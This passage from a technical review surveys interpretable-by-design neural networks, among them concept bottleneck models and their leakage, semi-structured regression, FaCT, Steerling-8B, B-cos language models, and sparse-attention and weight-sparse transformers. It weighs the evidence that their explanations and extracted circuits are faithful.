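The standard model in the first row reached the maximum worst-case change of 1.0, yet under masking it appears to use the right part of the image. These results don't conflict, because they concern different interventions. On the bird photographs, even masking shows no preference for the named part, since blacking out the tail changes the score for tail colour about as much as blacking out some other part of the bird. Raman and colleagues found the same pattern when they filled the masks with average colours instead of black.

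Some of these numbers are small because many concepts are absent from any given bird, and a score near zero has little room to fall. Raman and colleagues partly addressed this in a separate test on the tail by keeping only concept values that the encoder predicted with at least 75% confidence. Masks with a radius of up to 30% of the image's width still didn't change those scores much. Redundancy is harder to rule out, because an encoder might use the tail when it is visible and the breast when it isn't. Masking therefore shows that the tail isn't necessary, but not that the encoder ignores it.

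The intervention measure was lower when the training images contained more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 on images with eight shapes and 0.14 on the birds and scenes. The measure is weaker evidence about location because its formula doesn't hold the region fixed. Two red wings can differ in shade, so even an encoder that relied only on wings could score them differently.

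Faulty saliency methods are probably not the whole explanation for what Margeloiu and colleagues saw, because masking, which uses no saliency map, also suggests that bird encoders rely on much more than the named part. A map covering the whole bird is therefore believable, but this doesn't verify any particular map. A "leg color" map that misses the leg may still be wrong about which other pixels mattered. Neither team tested this by deleting a map's highest-ranked pixels and checking whether the concept score fell.

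### Why an encoder can ignore the named part

Raman and colleagues prove that correlated concepts make the named part dispensable. Suppose an encoder already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s different clues among them point to a further concept. When a clue is present, it is wrong with probability at most α, and each clue is present with probability at least β. Then some predictor of the further concept uses only the clues and has an error of at most

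$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The last term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With five clues, each present half the time and wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. An encoder could therefore predict tail colour correctly in 92% of images without using the tail. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but not that training will find it.

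The usual labels for the bird photographs make this shortcut even easier. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* explains that they come from a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels. An encoder that recognises the species can get every concept right from the species alone, including the leg colour of a bird whose legs are under water. The species-level labels agree with what annotators recorded for the individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, so concept accuracy far above that level is a sign that the encoder is predicting what is typical of the species.

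The audit also measured how accurately a classifier can identify species from the concepts alone. Given the annotators' concept labels for each photograph, the best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas concept models often exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, but the gap is large. Most of the extra information came from features with large receptive fields. The accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43% when a backbone restricted to BagNet patches replaced an ordinary ResNet-50.

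Constraining the encoder partly achieved what the concept layer had not. With species-level labels, even the restricted encoder predicted concepts about the body, wing and tail from the bird's head.

This also affects people who correct concept scores by hand. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species, the last layer learns to weight it as evidence about the species. When someone examines the beak and changes the score, the logit moves by a known amount, but that amount reflects the score's link to the species rather than the shape of the beak.

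### Leakage

Concept scores can also carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the encoder scores "red wing" at 0.90 for one and 0.96 for the other. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is perfect. If the last layer gives the concept a weight of 100, the contributions are 90 and 96, and a threshold of 93 separates the species. The contributions are exact, but a user who reads "red wing: 96" can't tell from the name what distinguished the two species.

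Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). The task was to classify digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false and a classifier using their true values could only guess. A classifier that used the encoder's scores instead was right 69% of the time.

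This happens because a score depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it ranks digits by how much they look like a 4. In this experiment, the score closely followed the main direction in which the digits varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

The encoder in this experiment finished training before the label was used. Joint training directly rewards the encoder for leaking information about the label, as Margeloiu and colleagues showed on knee X-rays with ten medical concepts. They trained models with a single concept each to predict the severity of arthritis. Predicting severity from the true value of the tenth concept alone gave a typical error of 0.80. A jointly trained model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 for a jointly trained model with all ten. When the encoder and the last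 layer were trained separately, the error was 0.79.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that is positive when at least two of them are true. They gave the bottleneck only two of the concepts. It ranked positive cases above negative ones 99.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a network that used the true values of those two concepts. Both concept scores contained information about the missing concept. Adding an unnamed variable to carry that information didn't help, because training didn't reliably put the information in that variable.

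Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the simplest kind of leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy from a high level to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines models with rounded scores and a separately trained encoder as free of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. Rounding doesn't solve the problem with the bird labels either, because 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify the species.

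*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage by comparing the predicted concept ĉ_i with its true value c_i:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells you about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label y. A low value is reassuring only if the network predicts the label from the concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the lowest score, 0.0017, predicted the label from the image instead, so leakage into its concept scores would not have improved its predictions.

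Some leakage may be worth having. If the named concepts don't cover everything the task requires, a model that uses only those concepts has to be less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that, in this case, restricting the last layer to the bottleneck can substantially harm the predictions. If so, it would be more honest to give the extra information its own path.

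### A free path beside the readable one

Concept embedding models have such a path, since they predict the label from the concept vectors. The CUB audit found that the scores users see are not enough to reconstruct the models' predictions, because the vectors held the missing information about the species. It also found that covering the part of the bird that a concept refers to barely changed the concept's score.

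Statisticians have studied a simpler design of this kind, called semi-structured regression, in which the prediction is the sum of a readable linear part and a free network. For a single feature x, with coefficient β and free network d, the model is

$$\eta = x\beta + d(x)$$

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, point out that β has no definite meaning here. The free network can also learn linear effects, so any amount m can move from one part to the other:

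$$x\beta + d(x) = x(\beta - m) + \big(d(x) + xm\big)$$

The predictions and the training loss stay the same, so training doesn't determine β. A reader who finds a coefficient of zero might conclude that the feature doesn't matter, even though the free network models its whole effect.

Rügamer and colleagues' remedy is to remove from the free network's output everything that a linear function of the readable features could have produced. Let X be the matrix of those features, with one row per observation. The projection onto the orthogonal complement of X is

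$$P^{\perp} = I - X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}$$

Multiplying the free output by this matrix leaves only the part that is uncorrelated with the features, in the sense that its dot product with every column of X is zero. With one feature, this means finding the slope m = x·d / x·x and subtracting the linear trend mx from d.

The table shows the calculation for the prices of three apartments. The feature is the number of beds relative to the average, and the model has learned β = 0.5.

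| | Apartment A | Apartment B | Apartment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beds relative to average, x | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Readable part, 0.5x | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Free network's output, d | −0.5 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Linear trend in d, 1.5x | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Free output after projection | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Readable part after adding the trend, 2x | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction | −1 | −2 | 3 |

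The trend is m = (0.5 + 0 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.5, so the coefficient for beds rises from 0.5 to 2. The remaining free output contains no linear effect of beds, and the predictions don't change.

The 2021 method applies the projection during training. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) shows that this can go wrong because networks train on small batches. If a batch has fewer observations than there are readable features, the projection sets the free part to zero. Rügamer therefore trains the network without restriction and moves the linear trend afterwards, as in the table. In simulations with known coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5, estimates from uncorrected models were typically off by more than 1.5, the average size of the coefficients. Corrected estimates were generally close to the true values.

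Absorption also happens with real data. In *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks*, Rügamer, Liew and colleagues (2024) predicted the turning forces in people's joints from movement sensors. Before the correction, the readable part of the model showed no effect for a sensor on the shank. Afterwards, it showed clear patterns, such as early readings having a negative effect on the turning force at the hip in the first half of the movement.

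The projection assumes that the designer has chosen the form of the readable part and that there are more observations than readable features. By convention, it also attributes to the readable part every trend the two parts could share. Suppose apartments with more beds also have brighter photographs, and a free network responds to brightness. The projection then attributes some of the effect of brightness to beds. The 2021 design avoids this by not projecting networks whose inputs don't appear in the readable part, but then a network that processes the photographs could detect the number of beds, and the effect of beds would stay in that network.

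The corrected coefficient also depends on the sample. The free output in the last example follows the curve 3x² − 2. In a sample of three apartments with x equal to 0, 1 and 2, the same model would have a coefficient of 6.2 for beds instead of 2. Each value correctly summarizes the trend in its own sample, but neither predicts how one more bed would change the price of a given apartment.

Even so, the method provides a rare guarantee that the free part contains no linear effect of the named features in that sample. Understanding what the free part does contain still requires a post hoc method.

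### FaCT: restricting the encoder as well

*FaCT* (2025), by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, has no unrestricted path around its concepts and also restricts the layers before them. Its backbone is built from B-cos layers, which compute an exact weighted sum of their inputs for any given image. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and describes each feature vector as a combination of a few of them. For the last block of a ResNet-50, the dictionary has 16,384 entries, and at most 16 are active at each position.

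The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the features, so anything it fails to reconstruct can't affect the prediction. The autoencoder also has no bias terms. This preserves the exact sums, which now come in two stages. Let U_{p,k} be the activation of concept k at position p, and let x_i be the input pixels. Then

$$z_c = \sum_k \sum_p \tilde{W}_{p,k}(U)\, U_{p,k}, \qquad \sum_p U_{p,k} = \sum_i \tilde{V}_{k,i}(x)\, x_i$$

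The logit z_c is a sum of concept contributions, and each concept's activation is a sum of pixel contributions. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, only the step from concepts to label is exact.

In one example, the network mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball, and heatmaps for the two logits didn't make clear why. The concept contributions from the extra stage showed that patterns resembling balls, jerseys and limbs had raised both logits.

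To test the contributions, the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance and recorded how fast the logit and the accuracy fell. Ranking concepts by FaCT's contributions produced steeper drops than ranking them by gradients or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance by randomly masking concepts. The advantage was largest in early layers. Part of it came from a few concepts that were active in every image, probably because they encode average features. When the researchers kept those concepts in place, the drops were less steep, but FaCT's contributions still did best. The comparison put Sobol indices at a disadvantage, because there were so many concepts that the researchers could compute only rough estimates of the indices.

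This is better evidence than the exact sum alone, because deleting one concept can change the coefficients of the others, as deleting a pixel can in any B-cos network. But it covers only the step from concepts to logit. Support for the step from pixels to concepts comes from the algebra of B-cos layers and from how people responded to the maps.

In one study, 38 volunteers saw the ten images that most strongly activated a concept and rated how easy the concept was to interpret on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the individual channels of a B-cos network. Some volunteers saw each concept with the pixel maps, and others saw it without them. For early-layer concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps, the maps raised ratings by about half a point. The real benefit may be smaller, because concepts chosen for their low ratings would tend to score somewhat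 higher on a second rating even without the maps. The ratings also measure the plausibility of the concepts rather than their faithfulness.

In exchange for exact traces, FaCT gives up a little accuracy and the guarantee that each concept has a name. The autoencoder's concepts are not specified in advance, so some have no obvious meaning. The paper tries to name them automatically by matching their activations to those of common English words in an image-text model. This method named the ball concept "balls", but it named the concept the paper had described as limbs "flexible".

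## Do partial constraints work in language models?

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, combines a layer of named concepts with an unconstrained path parallel to it. The layers before the concept layer form an unconstrained transformer, which alternates attention with MLPs, small networks that process each position in the text separately.

### How Steerling-8B splits a logit

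At each position, the backbone produces a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. An ordinary language model passes h straight to its head. In Steerling-8B, two small networks first turn h into concept values between 0 and 1. One network produces the values kᵢ of named concepts, from a library of more than 33,000. The other produces the values uⱼ of a larger set of concepts that the model discovers during training and that have no names. Each concept also has its own learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the concept layer rebuilds the hidden state from these vectors:

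$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \sum_i k_i K_i - \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The residual ε is whatever the concepts miss. The head is linear, so the logit of a token y with head weights W_y splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i\cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

With invented numbers, the logit for "goal" after "The striker scored a" might look like this:

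| Source | Value | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Football" | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| "Match reports" | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| "Personal finance" | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| All unnamed concepts | | | 1.7 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |
| Logit | | | 5.2 |

Setting "football" to 0 while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit by exactly 2.4, so the split satisfies the agreement condition with no error.

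The residual must also be held fixed during the edit. If the software recalculated it afterward, the residual would cancel the change and the logit would stay at 5.2. This is because substituting the definition of ε into the first equation gives h̄ = h, the hidden state that the backbone produced. In ordinary use, the concept layer therefore passes on the hidden state unchanged, and the split would be just as exact if random vectors replaced the learned ones.

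The split is informative only because of how Guide Labs trains the model. Training randomly sets parts of the residual to zero, which discourages the model from relying on it. Extra losses train the named concepts to match labels and the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out. They also penalise correlation between the two groups. For part of the training, the model uses the labels in place of its predicted concept values, which limits leakage.

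The labels come from another model, which Guide Labs trained to annotate text. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs checked the annotations by scoring, from 1 to 5, how well a concept fitted a passage. They counted a score of 2 as a success, meaning that the concept was at least minimally present. A concept's name may therefore describe some of its training passages only loosely.

The labels also apply to passages instead of single tokens. Training combines a concept's values k_t at the masked tokens of a passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

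$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Token values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 combine to 0.92, and three values of 0.54 combine to 0.90. The label therefore barely distinguishes a concept concentrated on one word from one spread over the passage, and the unconstrained layers determine which tokens the concept is attributed to.

### How much do the concepts carry?

In its announcement of *Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each token came from the concept layer on held-out text. In the invented example, the concept layer supplies 88% of the total contribution, but named concepts supply only 56% of the total and unnamed ones about a third. The published figure combines both kinds of concept, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction people can read.

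Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computing power. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately, separated named from unnamed concepts more cleanly, sent more of each prediction through concepts instead of the residual, and had concept vectors that fitted their labels better. The concepts evidently don't lose their meaning or their share of the prediction as models grow. But none of these four measures compares an attribution to the input with the effect of deleting words.

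*Steerling-8B*, a post on a discussion forum, raises the objection that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Every concept's contribution does enter the logit, which partly answers the objection. The objection is stronger when applied to the concepts' names. Because the concept values were trained to match the labels, a good match on similar text is weak evidence that a concept encodes nothing else. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, which would be leakage.

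The exact formula also doesn't cover how Guide Labs steers the model towards a topic. The software adds a concept's vector to the hidden state at several backbone layers, before the concept layer, so the free layers can transform it before it reaches the output. Guide Labs sets the strength of the addition from the vector's direct effect on the logits, which doesn't account for any changes those layers make.

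### A trained baseline for missing words

The concept split doesn't show which words led to the prediction. To find those words, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients and constrains the training task instead of the layers. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. This resembles the masked fine-tuning of RoBERTa but starts at the first training step. The mask token comes to represent "no information at this position", and Guide Labs uses it as the baseline for integrated gradients. A model trained only to predict the next token has no such baseline.

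Masked training satisfies the validity condition for deleting words, but it supports integrated gradients less well. Integrated gradients evaluates the model at mixtures of the mask token and the actual word. In training, each position held either the mask token or a word, never a mixture. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the path from the mask token to the actual word as a series of states the model was trained on.

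Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the drop in the logit after masking that word. Integrated gradients can give a different answer, even with a familiar baseline. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), it gives x₂ no credit, although setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output. Masking each word in turn would measure importance under this definition directly, but would take one run of the model per word.

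Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these passages caused the output. Finding them requires an additional network that translates the model's internal values into those used by a separate search index.

The concept bottleneck does not show how the backbone arrived at a value of 0.8 for "football". As with any concept bottleneck, a user would need a post hoc method to trace that value back through the backbone, which here has billions of unconstrained parameters.

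### Converting a pretrained model to B-cos layers

B-cos language models constrain the arithmetic of every layer, so they have no free block of this kind. *B-cos LM* starts from a pretrained model such as BERT, removes all bias terms, including those in attention and normalisation, and deletes the activation function in the classification head. It then replaces every weighted sum with a B-cos unit that starts from the old weights. The model learns the target task and adapts its weights to the new arithmetic in a single round of training with binary cross-entropy. A word's contribution is the dot product of its embedding (the vector that represents it at the input) and the coefficients of the network's linear summary.

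The table compares explanations of an ordinary BERT and a B-cos BERT by their comprehensiveness, which is the average drop, in percentage points, in the probability of the predicted class when the top-ranked 10% to 90% of words are masked. Higher scores are better. The DecompX method breaks a transformer's computation into contributions from each token.

| Explanation | News topics, ordinary / B-cos | Film reviews, ordinary / B-cos | Hate speech, ordinary / B-cos |
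|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 15.3 / 26.9 | 18.3 / 61.7 | 19.2 / 44.9 |
| LIME | 45.0 / 58.0 | 51.5 / 70.1 | 22.6 / 40.8 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 27.0 / 14.4 | 29.3 / 29.1 | 37.3 / 35.0 |
| SHAP, by sampling | 44.0 / 15.9 | 58.3 / 36.0 | 44.9 / 39.6 |
| DecompX | 52.2 / – | 57.9 / – | 44.9 / – |
| Built-in B-cos explanation | – / 64.2 | – / 75.3 | – / 59.7 |

The built-in explanation did best on all three tasks. Among post hoc methods, input times gradient and LIME scored higher on the B-cos model, but SHAP and a text-adapted version of integrated gradients scored lower. Integrated gradients had improved greatly in B-cos image networks, but that was on a localisation test. These results include no random ranking for comparison, so they don't show how much of each drop would occur whichever inputs were masked.

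*B-cos LM* adapts the grid pointing game to text by joining passages from different classes and measuring how much positive attribution falls on the correct passage. The built-in explanation scored 87.9% on news, 70.3% on film reviews and 77.6% on hate speech. On film reviews, SHAP on the ordinary model scored slightly higher, at 71.3%. Pretraining the B-cos version on general text for 20 extra rounds before training it on the task raised its film review score to 76.7%, so the design can score higher than the quick conversion does.

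In the image experiments, stronger alignment pressure kept helping, but on hate speech comprehensiveness peaked at about B = 1.5. At larger values, most words got attributions close to zero, which made them hard to rank. The constraint also worsened a bias in the model, though an explanation can make such a bias easier to find. Of the test examples containing the word "black", 49% had a positive label. The ordinary model predicted that label for 53% of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 for 57%, and the one with B = 2.5 for 74%.

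Five annotators rated explanations of 50 news and hate-speech examples from 1 to 5. They agreed more with the B-cos explanations than with three post hoc explanations of the ordinary model, and found them easier to understand. Both differences were statistically significant. The ratings measure how plausible people find the explanations, which is separate from what the deletion tests measure. All the experiments used text classifiers, so they don't show how well the method works in models that generate text.

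### Constraints that help people find circuits

Other designers want to help with a different kind of post hoc explanation, one that identifies a circuit. A circuit is a small set of internal components that is enough to produce a particular behaviour, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. The components may be neurons, single connections or attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel within a layer.

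Researchers find circuits in two main ways. Pruning fixes components at their average value, or at zero, and searches for the smallest remaining set that still performs the task. Activation patching uses two similar prompts, one that leads to the correct answer and a corrupted one that leads to a wrong answer. Suppose the correct token's logit is 4 above the wrong token's on the first prompt. Researchers copy one head's activation from the corrupted prompt into the run on the first prompt, and the lead drops to 1, so that head has an importance of 3. They rank all the heads by importance, keep the highest-ranked ones and freeze the rest. If the circuit must preserve 90% of the model's preference for the correct token, they add heads until the lead reaches 3.6.

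Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, constrain attention in models that have already been trained. They add a gate A_{ij} to each connection between positions i and j. The gate is open (1) with a probability that depends on the query q_i, which represents what position i looks for, and the key k_j, which represents what position j offers:

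$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big)$$

A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero, whereas ordinary attention weights can be tiny but are never zero. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near that of the original model. On average, only 0.22% of the connections remained active in GPT-2, a small language model, and 0.44% in the larger OLMo-7B.

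In one test, GPT-2 was given a string of letters followed by an almost complete copy, and had to finish the copy. It took 9 attention heads to account for 90% of the sparse version's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 for the original. The selected heads in the sparse version also had a cleaner pattern, in which each position attended to one earlier position at a fixed distance.

Draye and colleagues then used tasks such as copying the right person's name, choosing a number larger than an earlier one, and filling in an argument name in a function's documentation. Averaged over 20 prompts per task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than the originals. The head counts are stronger evidence because, with more than 99% of connections closed, a sparse model would probably have fewer connections in its circuits even if its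 computation were organised no better. Draye and colleagues also compared the sparse models only with the originals, not with copies given the same extra training without the penalty, so the sparsity may not account for the whole difference.

In an attribution graph, which traces how internal features influence each other and the output, a connection with a closed gate contributes exactly zero, so researchers don't need to test it. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads carried 80% of the influence of features for "large" on the logit for "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model.

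These graphs rely on a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLPs with sparse features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small logical model that a transcoder can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations while still matching the model's behaviour. Sparse attention doesn't prevent this error.

### Training with most weights at zero

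In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrain the weights from the start of training. After every training step, they keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero.

Gao and colleagues trained their models to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right answer. One task was to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, and another was to remember whether a variable held a set or a string. They fixed the removed components at their average values from pretraining. The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of a dense model with similar pretraining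 loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces two signals, one that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose the tasks because the circuits looked simple.

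In the reverse test, they removed only the circuit's nodes, which severely damaged the model's performance. The circuits were therefore both sufficient for the tasks and necessary for good performance on them.

A circuit for closing nested lists allowed a more demanding test, because it predicted mistakes. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Both changes caused the predicted mistakes. The dilution also affected the unpruned model, so the circuit had captured something about how that model works.

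### One weight at a time

A circuit explains what components do in one task, but a weight may have other roles elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across ordinary text. They sampled weights from the MLP layers, set each one to zero in turn, and recorded where the predictions changed most. They then had a language model write candidate rules in Python, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

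To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it elsewhere lowers the loss only to 2.009, which recovers 10%. A rule passed if restoring the weight recovered at least 75% of the effect where the rule applied and at most 25% elsewhere, and if the rule covered no more than half of the text. The table shows how many non-zero weights had a rule that held reliably on ten new samples of text.

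| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models from *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) make the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Part of the gap may exist because few individual weights in dense models have large effects, and small effects are harder to measure. But the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects.

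The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also refer mostly to the current word and its immediate neighbours, so a weight whose role depends on the meaning of a sentence would fail the test. Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable rule.

### How normalisation undid softmax linear units

An earlier design constrained the neurons' activations instead of their weights. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced softmax linear units, which multiply each neuron's value by its share in a softmax over the layer:

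$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

These units favour one strongly active neuron over a pattern spread across many. With four neurons, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) become (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95% of the signal, while (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which keeps 37%. The units were meant to push the network to give each feature its own neuron. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that they did increase the share of neurons that respond to a single concept people can recognise.

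The units alone made the models worse at predicting text, so Elhage and colleagues added layer normalisation after them. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides the results by their standard deviation. It turns the first pattern into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and the second into (1, 1, −1, −1). Both vectors have length 2, so the spread-out pattern reaches the next layer as strongly as the concentrated one. Performance recovered, but the network could again pass on features spread over many neurons, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that it did. Someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation would easily miss these features.

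Leo Gao's forum post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains why it is safer to constrain the weights. If the weight connecting two components is zero, they don't interact through that connection, and no later rescaling can restore it.

It is uncertain how much neurons need to be constrained before they are useful for explaining a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. If this holds widely, comparisons between constrained and dense models should use the best available circuit-finding method for each, because a poor method for the dense model could exaggerate the benefit of the constraint.

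### Is a smaller circuit more faithful?

Drori repeated the weight-sparse experiment on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits for matching a pronoun to a name and for choosing between "him" and "her". On a third task, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was smaller. Drori also found several signs that the circuits misrepresented the models they came from.

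One check used a task that the model had no reason to have learned. The correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. Pruning can therefore also find a circuit for a real task that the model performs in some other way.

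In one circuit for the pronoun task, an attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the pruned model. The circuit still worked only because the remaining nodes responded to names and almost nothing else. Pruning also changed what other nodes responded to. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model.

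The clearest failure concerned sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun that matches the first name. Drori pruned with sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can get these right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both people have the same gender, the second rule is always wrong. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave the right answer almost no probability, so these circuits had been right on the pruning data for the wrong reason.

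Layer normalisation is partly responsible, because it can make a circuit look strong when the search has deleted everything that competed with it. Suppose a layer holds a value of 3 in the direction of the right answer and 4 in a perpendicular direction. The total length is 5, so normalisation turns the 3 into 0.6, ignoring the subtraction of the mean. If pruning removes the 4, the same 3 becomes 1. Freezing the divisor at its value in the full model prevents this, and it led to much larger circuits. Those circuits handled same-gender sentences better in Drori's larger model but worse in the smaller one.

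Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their average values. Drori mostly set them to zero because that gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. These results count against the pruning method and against circuit size as a goal, but they don't show that sparse training itself fails. In a comment on the post, one researcher suggests removing random or deliberately chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, because a search that always removes all of them can pick nodes whose effects happen to cancel.

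*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested vision transformers with stricter controls. Zhang set 70% or 90% of the weights to zero after training, then trained the models further. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and Zhang compared only circuits that did so equally well. Zhang also limited normalisation so that it could not amplify the remaining nodes, and gave an extra dense model the same further training without pruning.

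Under these conditions, the average circuit in the original model contained 15.0% of the nodes. Circuits in the main pruned models were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. They contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights everywhere. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned circuits would have looked smaller.

Zhang also tested whether circuits extracted in this way capture what a decision depends on. In a model damaged by pruning, restoring the deleted weights inside a class's original circuit undid most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid far less of it.

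Zhang's models were image classifiers pruned after ordinary training, so the result doesn't overturn the 16-fold reduction in language models trained with sparse weights from the start. Drori's partial replication, which counted nodes, also suggests that the reduction doesn't come only from counting weights. But circuit size only measures how much someone has to read. Faithfulness has to be tested on the full model, as in the test that showed its mistakes with nested lists. Gao and colleagues say that replacing nodes with averages is not a perfect measure of faithfulness.

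### From a sparse model to a dense one

People mostly use dense models, so a sparse model would be more useful if its circuits also explained a dense one. Gao and colleagues explored this with bridges, which translate between the activations of the two models before every attention and MLP layer. They trained a new sparse model together with its bridges to match an existing dense model. One part of the loss penalizes inaccurate translation in either direction. Another trains mixed runs, which switch from one model to the other at a bridge, to match the dense model's predictions.

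In one test, they edited a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. On a string that began with a double mark, they changed the channel to its value for a single mark and translated the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In another test, they edited a channel that indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after "return True", as it would after "while True", but the effect was weaker.

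The edits show that the sparse model can help people find directions in the dense model that predictably control its output. They provide less evidence about how the dense model computes the signals along those directions. Two models can hold matching information at each layer but compute it differently, and the bridge itself can create part of the match.

Gao and colleagues found that long lists also led dense models of similar ability to close nested lists incorrectly, as they had predicted from the sparse circuit. This is further evidence that the sparse and dense models share a mechanism, but a dense model might fail on long lists for some other reason. A stronger test would use a bridged pair, choose inputs on which two plausible mechanisms lead to different answers, and check whether the dense model's answers match those of the mechanism found in the sparse circuit.

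## What do the constraints cost in accuracy, computation and flexibility?

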